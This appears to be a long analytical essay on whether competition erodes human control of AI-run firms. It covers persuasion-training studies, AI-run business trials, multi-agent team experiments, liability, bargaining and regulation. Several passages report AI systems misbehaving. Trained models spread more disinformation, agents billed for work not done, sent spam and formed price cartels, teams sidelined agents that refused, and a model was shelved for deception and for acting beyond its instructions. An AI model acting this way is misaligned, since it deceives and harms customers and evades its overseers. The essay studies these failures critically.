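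Firms in which people approve few decisions grow faster overall, because most of them use a lot of AI. But among firms with similar AI use, those that keep human approval grow two points faster. Average human control would still fall at first, since the faster-growing firms have mostly given it up. The fall might not last, because a founder would do best by combining heavy AI use with human approval.

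### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Competition could also change how AI systems behave once people have handed decisions to them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, 20 simulated people read two versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, on the audience's reasons as well. Another AI system checked the models' writing for dishonest or harmful content.

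These are the shares of messages it flagged before and after training with the audience's reasons:

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
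| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's largest increase, 188.6% for disinformation, was in Qwen's posts, where the rate went from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama produced less disinformation on the same task after training.

Nobody approved the messages before or after training, so the experiment doesn't compare different levels of human control. But it does allow a rough estimate of the sales an organization would lose by using an honest reviewer. After training, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of contests against the untrained model's. If a reviewer had discarded the 2.6% of pitches that were flagged, the trained model would still have won at least 53.3%. In this market, the reviewer's wages would probably matter more than the lost sales. The trained model's advantage also seems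 to hold with real people, who chose its pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Businesses run by AI agents

A more direct test is to see how a business does without people making its decisions. Andon Labs has tried this, starting with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and later opening Andon Market and a café in Stockholm. Lichtenberg reports that its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that humans probably couldn't run the vending machine much better. Petersson thought AI was about two years from being able to run a company like Walmart and five from running health care. But Andon Labs offers a platform for AI-run companies, so it has a commercial interest in such forecasts.

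Its more complicated businesses have struggled. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a September report that Andon Market was losing money fast. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the Stockholm café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days it spends at least as much on AI as it takes in.

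Agents that started businesses from scratch did no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial that gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had spent nearly $3,200, mostly on AI computing. One model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Another, Grok 4.5, collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam.

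A newer trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used stronger models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but sold nothing. A business selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

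These trials had no comparison group of people with the same money, time and rules, and few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours, so the trials don't show that human managers would have done better. But none of the 22 new businesses made a profit, so there is no sign yet that leaving people out gives a business a large advantage. Andon Labs' shop and café are protected from market selection because the company can keep them open as experiments.

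Simulations can cover longer periods. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and must deal with suppliers that may try to exploit it. The test ranks models by how well they run the business, but doesn't measure whether a firm gains by removing people from decisions.

On the technology podcast Latent Space, Andon Labs' founders discussed agents that formed price cartels. A human manager who knew the law might have refused to join one, so handing over control could be profitable in such a market, at least until a regulator noticed. However, a cartel also lets other firms charge high prices, which makes it easier for firms with expensive oversight to survive.

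### Teams of agents

A firm that hands most of its work to AI will probably use many agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on ten consulting and two software tasks. In each task, the best result for the business conflicted with ethical behaviour. On average, teams got better business results but scored lower on ethics.

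For Claude Opus 4.1, the gap in ethics was 2.92 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after excluding refusals. When some agents in a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued working. This resembles Kulveit and colleagues' claim that those who resist will be displaced, although here it happened inside one organization, without competition from another.

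In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Software that met the budget therefore had to miss at least half of the cases.

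The teams had one agent as project manager and eight as programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. More capable models therefore don't reliably make teams safer or less safe.

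Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole system. Across all the models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference fell to 0.039 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

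The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements. Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help.

Agents that serve different people have similar trouble. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several users shared a resource. In one set of scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team with one agent per researcher achieved 30%. Larger teams also left more agents idle. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

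Adding a lead agent helped these teams. In a simulated clinic, even without a lead, clear instructions raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams in booking urgent patients from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent.

Both studies suggest that organizations work better when someone has clear responsibility or everyone has clear procedures. But all the leads in these studies were AI agents, so a firm that needs someone in charge could use an AI agent and have no human control. It's also unclear whether a team that ignored safety would lose business, because the cheapest sepsis software misses the most patients. That depends on whether the missed cases harm the hospital as well as its patients.

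### What market selection rewards

Even if oversight lowers profits, firms that keep it may survive. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the most possible. Milton Friedman's claim that only profit maximizers survive holds only if the most profitable firms expand until the others can't cover their costs.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that maximizing profit can shorten a firm's life. In their model, a firm's earnings vary by chance, and the firm fails if its reserves run out. A firm maximizes the expected value of payments to its owners, who prefer money sooner, by paying out everything above a certain level of reserves. A long enough run of bad years will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that keep more in reserve may survive forever. If new firms vary enough in how they behave, almost all the firms left after a long time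 will be ones that didn't maximize profit.

For example, suppose two firms each start with $3 million, and each year each firm has a 60% chance of earning $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. One pays its owners everything above $3 million, and fails after about 21 years on average. The other never pays anything out, and its chance of ever failing is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%.

Human oversight could work like these reserves if it lowers profit in most years but prevents a rare disaster. However, a company that grows quickly and then collapses may control more of the economy while it lasts than a careful one that survives but stays small.

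This protection could also weaken as AI improves. Reserves will still be useful because chance will still matter, but a fully automated firm can hold them too. Human checks help a firm survive only if people catch dangerous mistakes that its AI systems would miss. Falling costs would also make it harder for less profitable firms to survive in the way Alchian describes. If the price of a set of accounts fell to $10, the careful accounting firm would lose $3.30 on each one.

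### Someone to answer for the result

Organizational ecologists expect selection to favour accountable organizations, but this may not protect human control. They use "accountable" mostly to mean that an organization keeps good records, which AI systems may do more thoroughly than people.

Courts and customers may want more than records. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such rulings give firms a reason to prevent mistakes, but they don't require a person to make the decisions.

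Whether liability makes human review worthwhile depends on how often AI is wrong. Let e be the share of AI decisions that are harmful mistakes, c the share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches, L the cost of each mistake to the firm, and k the cost of reviewing one decision. Review pays for itself if:

e × c × L > k

Suppose an insurer's AI system makes a harmful mistake in 1% of claims, each mistake costs the insurer $10,000, and a reviewer catches half of them. Reviewing a claim then saves $50 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs $5. If the error rate falls to 0.01%, reviewing a claim saves only 50 cents. Each mistake would have to cost more than $100,000 for a $5 review to be worthwhile again. That could happen if the same fault affected thousands of claims before anyone noticed. However, reviewers who almost never see a mistake may become worse at spotting one.

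While AI systems are new, a company that sells liability insurance to such firms has little idea how often the systems fail, and may charge less if a person checks their work. After enough years of claims, it might discover that human checks make no difference and stop offering the discount.

Some customers may want a person to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A patient might want a doctor to decide whether to continue treatment, even if software would make the same choice. Such demand could survive any improvement in AI if enough customers will pay more for a human decision.

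### Whether people's judgement still adds value

People may notice problems that an automated organization would miss. *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed*, by Logothetis, summarizes a theoretical paper by Constantiou, Joshi and Stelmaszak. They argue that letting software interpret an organization's surroundings could make the organization more efficient, but leave its members unable to recognize the software's biases or notice that conditions have changed. Senior managers could also find it hard to take part in the interpretation. The researchers don't test how often any of this happens.

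AI agents still make mistakes that a person would probably catch. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent by asking it to buy items for a conference, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A manager could have found the mistakes by comparing the records with the deliveries.

Hendrycks doubts that human judgement will keep its value. Varied groups often decide better than one expert, but this may not be a reason to keep people involved, since adding toddlers to a jury of adults wouldn't improve its verdicts. If AI systems become better than people at every part of a decision, including spotting each other's mistakes, human involvement may only slow them down. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible as a forecast than as a description of today's firms. It may become true of routine decisions long before rare or disputed ones.

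### Signing without understanding

A firm could keep a person's signature on every decision and still have little human control. In August 2026, Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). This review probably counts as human control, because the reviewers could check the worker's hours and could refuse. A manager who approved loan refusals from a system whose reasoning they couldn't follow would have little control, because they could formally reverse any refusal but wouldn't know which ones to reverse.

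Competition may favour firms where people approve decisions without reviewing them. Suppose a rule or an insurance policy requires human approval for each of the 2,000 decisions a firm makes a day. If each decision takes ten minutes to read properly, the firm needs 42 people working eight hours each. One person could approve all 2,000 in the same eight hours without reading them, spending about 14 seconds on each. If customers and insurers can't tell the difference, the firm that employs one person will have much lower costs.

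A firm or an outside auditor could test human reviewers by slipping 100 known mistakes into the decisions awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers reject. Careful reviewers might reject 90, while someone who barely reads the decisions might reject three. If an insurer based its premiums on the results, firms would have a reason to pay for careful reviewers, as long as the mistakes they caught would have cost more than their wages.

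## What people can steer, and whether anyone can bargain with selection

Insurance premiums that reward careful review would favour careful firms without government action. According to Premise 4, people cannot redirect selection by refusing, bargaining or legislating, so efforts like this fail. Refusing and bargaining need no new law, so managers, owners, workers and customers could try them today.

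### What each group can steer

A manager who refuses to hand decisions to AI keeps people in charge of them in one firm, for as long as the owners agree. If a firm with 2% of its industry's output stays at 0.9 on the scale of human control used earlier while every other firm falls to 0.3, average control in the industry is 0.312 instead of 0.3. If the firm loses half its market share because of the refusal, the average is 0.306. The manager's example could matter more than the firm itself, since managers elsewhere may copy a refusal that turns out well.

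Owners can replace the manager, accept lower profits or keep a losing business open, as Andon Labs does with its shop. They also decide which new firms get money, so they do some of the selecting. A fund that refuses to back firms without human reviewers changes little if a dozen other funds will back them. A fund that owns shares in all of an industry's large firms has more influence, because it could ask all of them to keep the same reviews and it gains little when one takes customers from another. But it would also profit if they all cut their wage bills, so it may not want to ask.

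Workers can obstruct a firm's adaptation because the firm still needs them while it changes. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage as AI alternatives appear. Selection also weakens unions, because workers can't strike against a competitor that doesn't employ them. The staff of an old translation agency can strike against the agency, but not against an AI-native rival that never hired translators, and a long strike might send the rival more customers.

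The exception is staff whom the new firms also need. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes AI start-ups as unusually dependent on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology companies. OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in August 2026, shortly after losing several senior safety staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought more researchers would have left without the pause.

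Scarce staff don't always push for caution, though. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him (Audacy, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*). Between the two decisions, most of the company's employees threatened to leave. Many of them held a financial stake in the company, so they were something like owners as well as workers.

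Customers do much of the selecting. One household makes little difference to an insurer, but a hospital group that buys for a million patients could keep a supplier with human reviewers in business. Customers can reward human control only if they can see it, and only while they have money to spend. They may also leave the choice to AI agents. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of agents that shop and negotiate for people, expects users to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. Someone who lets an agent pick an insurer may never tell it whether they care about human review of claims.

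Voters have a power that the other groups mostly lack, since the laws they support can bind firms that nobody has founded yet.

People's ability to steer a change depends less on whether it happens through adaptation or selection than on how many of them would have to act together and what one of them would lose by acting alone. Adaptation can leave little choice, as when a manager automates because the bank has made it a condition of the next loan, while selection by customers and investors consists entirely of human choices. Three lenders who finance most of an industry could redirect selection within a month if competition law allowed it. Ten thousand frightened managers would find it much harder to redirect their own adaptation, although each has the formal power to refuse.

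### How much time there is

A small disadvantage leaves people decades in which to organize, and a large one leaves a few years. Let R be the output of firms with human control divided by the output of their rivals. If the first group grows more slowly by a fraction d each year, then after t years:

R(t) = R(0) × (1 − d)ᵗ

For example, if d is 5% and the rivals grow by 10%, firms with human control grow by 4.5%, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. The two groups reach parity when R equals 1, which takes ln R(0) / −ln(1 − d) years. In the earlier example of 100 firms, R starts at 4:

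| Disadvantage per year (d) | Years until parity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 138 |
| 5% | 27 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 30% | 4 |

The last row is an extreme case. If the rivals grew by 10% a year, firms with human control would have to shrink by 23%.

Nobody has measured d. Kharazian and colleagues found a 10% gain in staff over two years among heavy AI adopters, which would correspond to a d of just under 5%, but this is weak evidence about firms that differ in who makes the decisions. The true d could be zero, or negative if human review prevents costly mistakes.

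The formula also holds d constant, although d would probably rise as AI improves and fall if customers began to pay for human decisions. Parity is also reversible. The formula's most important omission is adaptation, because it assumes that no firm ever switches from one group to the other.

Suppose d is 5% and firms with 5% of the human-controlled output also switch to the other way of working each year. Parity then comes in about seven years instead of 27. Switching alone, with no difference in growth, would take about nine. A campaign that stopped the switching would delay parity by 20 years, while one that removed the growth disadvantage would delay it by only about two. Switching matters more here because each switch shrinks one group and enlarges the other at the same time. Other rates would give different results, but people who want to slow the change should probably worry about imitation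 at least as much as about bankruptcy.

### What a bargain needs

Selection cannot accept terms or keep them, so people can bargain only with the competing organizations or with their investors, lenders, computing providers, workers, insurers and customers. If every hotel in a city agreed to keep people on its booking desk, a newcomer could still open an automated hotel and take half their guests without anyone breaking the agreement.

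It is often better to bargain with suppliers than with the competing firms, because new firms need suppliers too. Three companies dominate the market for business AI models. If their contracts required AI purchasing agents to ask a person before paying large invoices, for instance, that rule would reach far more firms than any agreement among the firms themselves. But these suppliers earn more when customers delegate more to AI, and a determined firm could avoid the rule by running an open model on its own computers. Insurers have a better motive to support such rules, since they pay for some of the mistakes.

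Whoever the partner is, the bargain has to cover most of the market. By the same formula, if firms with 90% of an industry's output keep an agreement that reduces their output relative to outsiders' by 10% a year, the outsiders catch up in about 21 years. Raising coverage to 99% extends this only to about 44 years. Even a small gap in coverage eventually undoes the bargain if the disadvantage persists and outsiders can expand freely.

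New firms create a gap in an agreement even when every existing firm has signed. The agreement can survive their entry only if they need something the signatories control, such as a licence to use a payment network, or if customers refuse to deal with firms that haven't signed.

The parties must also be able to check that the others are complying. This would be difficult for an agreement to keep humans in control, because outsiders can't easily tell whether people are reviewing decisions carefully or just signing them. Planting mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them would help, but rivals would have to let an outsider do this.

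How well bargaining works depends partly on what the competitors want. If every accounting firm would rather keep having partners check its work, and would stop only for fear of losing to the others, an agreement makes them all better off, and the main obstacle is whether they trust each other to keep it. A firm whose owner cares only about growth has no reason to join. The others would have to pay it, exclude it or accept that it will keep growing.

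### Whether AI could do the bargaining

Many bargains fail because it costs too much to find the people affected, agree on terms and enforce them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and its neighbours could often settle matters privately. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make bargaining cheap. In Krier's imagined example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name one price for a factory's extra emissions.

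Bargaining could preserve human control in the same way. Suppose an insurer can save $50,000 a year by dropping its last human reviewer, and each of its 20,000 customers would pay up to $4 a year to keep one. Together they would pay up to $80,000, but no single customer would pay $50,000. Their agents could agree within seconds to collect $2.50 a year from each customer and pay the insurer to keep the reviewer.

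Some customers would instruct their agents to offer nothing, expecting the others to pay. Krier considers the reverse problem, in which homeowners demand absurd sums from a developer, and proposes a club that combines everyone's private minimum into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Homeowners who overstate their minimum then risk losing the deal. Discouraging customers from offering too little would require a different rule, perhaps one that cancels the review unless nearly everyone pays.

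Much also depends on who holds the right at the start, which Krier accepts is a collective choice that agents can't make for people. If customers have a right to human review, the insurer would have to pay them $80,000 to save $50,000, so it won't automate. If the insurer is free to automate, customers have to pay it $50,000 to keep the reviewer. They can in this example, but if falling wages cut what each can afford to $1, their agents can raise only $20,000 and the insurer replaces the reviewer. Having the right wouldn't fully protect poor customers, because they might sell it cheaply, like the farmer in Krier's example who sells pollution rights because of an urgent need for cash.

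Cheap bargaining would help with new firms, since agents could contact each one on the day it opened. But if customers paid every new firm to keep human reviewers, people might start firms just to collect the payment. Krier also concedes that agreements still need courts to enforce them, that rulers can break their own promises, and that some people, such as a terrorist with a pathogen, would not take part in bargaining.

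Better verification might help more than faster negotiation. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes agents that would check agreements as well as make them. An agent that could inspect how a firm handles claims without exposing its trade secrets would solve one of the hardest problems above. But a customer who never looks at what an agent has agreed to gives up some of the control the agent was meant to preserve.

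### Unions and co-operatives

Jedlička cites the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, as an early case of organized resistance to AI. Its members went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that followed, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, can't treat AI output as a writer's work, and has to tell writers when material it gives them came from AI.

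This was a real bargain, and it covered much of the industry because the major studios negotiate together. It preserved some human control inside those studios, which is evidence that refusal can work. But it binds only companies that want to hire the union's members. A producer that makes films from AI-written scripts doesn't need to sign, and if audiences like the films, that producer can grow without breaking any agreement. The union must also renegotiate every few years, and it will have less leverage each time if the studios need writers less.

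Worker co-operatives, which their workers own and run, avoid the conflict between staff and owners. Burdín (2014), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?*, found that co-operatives in Uruguay had about a 29% lower risk of closing than conventional firms. This is evidence against the idea that competition quickly eliminates firms in which ordinary workers have a say.

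Durable firms can exist without ever gaining much market share. Co-operatives, for example, remain rare in most countries, partly because people seldom start them and partly because outside investors usually want votes and a share of the profits in return for their money. The members of a co-operative could also vote to let AI make most of its decisions, in which case worker ownership would protect their income better than their control over the firm.

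### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI's history shows how much pressure the need for capital can put on an unusual structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019, saying it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, it created a company that paid investors only up to a cap. By the end of 2024 it wanted to raise still more, and wrote that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." Its new plan would have ended the non-profit's control. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its structure was a disadvantage in a more competitive market, and pointed to the growing popularity of rivals' models.

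So far this fits premise 4 closely. OpenAI had an unusual check on profit, found that it made capital harder to raise, and proposed to remove it. The prospect of falling behind was enough to cause this, without any rival putting OpenAI out of business.

But OpenAI's non-profit kept control in the end. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the intended beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, reviewed the plan with California's attorney general for more than a year. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the terms. The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

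Investors gained too, because under the structure OpenAI describes, all stockholders share proportionally in any rise in the company's value. A bargain with investors can therefore leave some control with others, although in this case two public officials with legal powers took part.

It is unclear how much the non-profit's control over OpenAI matters in practice. Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen said that it "is illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's clearest attempt to overrule the company's leadership was its removal of Altman, which failed within days. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the original plan, thinks that how OpenAI uses the new structure may matter more than the legal terms.

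### Restraint by AI companies

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. Despite heavy competitive pressure, the company held back a product because it too readily acted outside human direction.

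Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did limited harm to OpenAI's business. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was running businesses in Andon Labs' trial by November 30. Customers also have reasons to avoid a model that deceives them. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers want but that leaves people with less control.

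Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally. Companies have written policies that allow for market pressures. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more explicit. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version cites a "collective action problem": if one developer paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, where necessary, in two situations:

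- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

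The second promise meets all the requirements for a bargain because it covers every competitor, including those about to enter, and depends on evidence. Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless rival, which is the situation the selection argument is about. Anthropic would still have to publish reports on its risks, but it hasn't committed to waiting.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic would behave recklessly in such a race. It may never have been able to keep its earlier pledge, and keeping a modest promise is better than breaking an ambitious one. But the change is good evidence that competition weakens restraint even before a rival has overtaken anyone. Anthropic says that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

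Private coordination is the remaining option. OpenAI has proposed working with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so it would be easier to include them all than to include every hotel or accounting firm. The companies would still need to verify each other's claims, and an agreement about dangerous models wouldn't stop their customers from removing people from ordinary decisions. Proposals to pace AI development by law are partly an attempt to overcome these limits.

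### Whether conflict would slow the process

Jedlička expects conflict to alter the path and points to earlier revolts against machines. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The people AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than either group. Jedlička adds that resistance could grow even if AI isn't responsible for most job losses, because it depends on whom the public blames.

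Such resistance would slow the automation that provokes it. Jedlička thinks people could react before the most capable systems exist, because they expect those systems to arrive. The "social singularity" in the paper's title is the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the technology.

This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which people only watch. It also applies to the time-to-parity formula, which leaves out any effect of people's actions on d. But negative feedback must be strong enough and arrive in time. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any eruption.

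The best reply comes from Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that people who noticed what was happening might coordinate to protect their economic position through the state and culture, but the companies that gain from replacing them would be using their growing wealth to influence both. Jedlička, whose own account partly supports this, predicts a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that grows with the AI economy. Their jobs and investments depend on AI, and they would defend it against its opponents.

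Gradual change may also produce less anger than Jedlička expects. The small Danish firms that adopted AI mostly hired fewer people and didn't dismiss anyone. Someone who never got a job has no employer to strike against and no colleagues to organize with. By the time enough people feel the loss, strikes may be much less effective.

Resistance is therefore most likely to last if people turn it into rules while they still have leverage. Jedlička offers a precedent from British railways, where companies had built lines of different widths and fought over which should prevail until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. The Act left existing broad-gauge lines in place but required most new passenger lines to use the standard width, including lines built by companies founded later.

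## Laws and public institutions that change which organizations survive

Parliament could enforce a standard track width because railway companies needed an Act of Parliament before they could force landowners to sell. Governments have comparable powers over many industries. If they can use these powers to keep people in charge of important decisions, and competition doesn't undo the result, premise 4 is false.

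### Where a law can act

Laws can affect which firms start, grow and fail, and how much firms may differ in the first place.

| Where the law acts | A rule that would favour human control | How a firm could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | License only insurers whose staff can reverse a claims decision | Get a licence in another state |
| Growth | Buy public services only from firms with human reviewers | Keep reviewers in one division, for public contracts |
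| Failure | Make firms pay in full for harm from unreviewed decisions | Hold so few assets that it goes bankrupt before it pays |
| What may vary | Forbid any lender to refuse a loan without a human decision | Pay someone to approve refusals unread |

Regulators can keep almost all new companies out of an industry. Between 1950 and 1974, the federal board that regulated American airlines received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none. Dozens of new airlines started after Congress removed the controls in 1978.

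Some rules on growth would protect jobs without keeping people in control. Harré, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, suggests taxing labour and capital equally. If an employer pays 25% tax on wages and 5% on software, software that costs the same as a worker before tax costs 16% less after tax. Removing that gap would keep more people employed, but Andon Market shows that a firm can employ people who decide very little. A government could come closer to protecting human control by scoring bids for public contracts on how well people and AI complement each other, which Harré also mentions.

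Antitrust law could help or hurt. Blocking mergers leaves customers more firms to choose from, including some with human reviewers. But the same law may stop competitors from agreeing to keep their reviewers.

A bailout suspends selection by keeping a failing firm alive. The American government rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, when they would probably have closed or been broken up otherwise. A government could also rescue firms in which humans keep a lot of control, but governments mostly rescue firms that are too big to let fail, regardless of how they make decisions.

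A limit on how firms may vary works differently because it sets a minimum level of human control. In the earlier example of 100 firms, selection alone could lower average control to 0.3. If a law required every firm to stay at 0.6 or above and all of them obeyed, selection could not lower the average below 0.6, even if human review were very expensive.

### When obeying pays

Let c be what it costs a firm each year to keep people in charge, after subtracting anything it gains from better decisions or loyal customers. Let q be the probability that a regulator catches a firm that breaks the rule, and F the penalty. A firm that cares only about money will obey if:

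qF > c

If c is 8% of revenue and q is 20%, F must exceed 40% of a year's revenue. Actual fines are far smaller. The maximum fine for a large company under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. A firm with these costs would find it cheaper to pay that fine every year than to obey, even if the regulator always caught it.

Losing a licence is a bigger threat. If a firm earns a profit of 10% of revenue and is worth 15 times its annual profit, closing it costs its owners 150% of a year's revenue. That is enough to deter them if q is above about 5%. But a regulator may hesitate to close an insurer with ten million customers, and owners who expect leniency will act as if F were smaller.

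It may be easier to raise q, the share of rule-breaking firms that are caught. If planting known mistakes in the work that human reviewers check let a regulator catch 80% of these firms, a fine of just over 10% of revenue would be enough.

Harré recommends graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with each violation. They are one of eight principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that manage shared resources well. Among Maine lobster fishers, an intruder first gets a warning, then finds their traps tampered with, then loses gear, and finally loses access to the fishing ground.

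Harré illustrates the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players serves one year less in jail by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both betray than if neither does. Harré adds a penalty of λk years for each betrayal, where k is the number of times the player has betrayed before and λ sets the severity. Betrayal lengthens the player's own sentence once λk exceeds 1, which happens after three betrayals if λ is 0.4.

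Escalating penalties work less well when violations are hard to see. Suppose a firm saves 8% of revenue a year by breaking a rule, and a regulator has a 20% chance of catching it each year (q). The fine is 15% of revenue the first time, 30% the second and 45% the third. The expected fine exceeds the saving only after the firm has been caught twice, which takes ten years on average. Lobster fishers can detect violations sooner because they can see each other's buoys. Harré expects forward-looking agents, especially AI systems, to behave well from the start because they foresee the later penalties. But a firm that foresees them could also break the rule until it has been caught twice and then stop.

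Even a rule that every firm obeys can fail if some competitors are outside its reach. Raising the fine doesn't help with this. If foreign insurers can sell to the same customers without paying for reviewers, domestic insurers bear an 8% cost that their rivals avoid, and will tend to lose business. Let t be the extra cost that the government imposes on outsiders who sell in its market. The rule then needs a second condition:

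t ≥ c

A government could respond by testing the reviewers of every insurer that sells in the country, wherever the insurer is based. It could instead subsidize domestic firms, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

### Rules that held and rules that did not

Organizational ecologists have measured how some laws changed the number of organizations founded. In a 1997 study of Massachusetts railways, Dobbin and Dowd found that investors founded more of them when the state provided capital or tolerated cartels than when it enforced competition. In a 1998 study of American breweries during the decades when individual states were banning alcohol, Wade, Swaminathan and Saxon found that a ban in one state tended to encourage brewing in neighbouring states, at least at first. So laws can strongly affect founding, but part of the effect may be to move it across a border.

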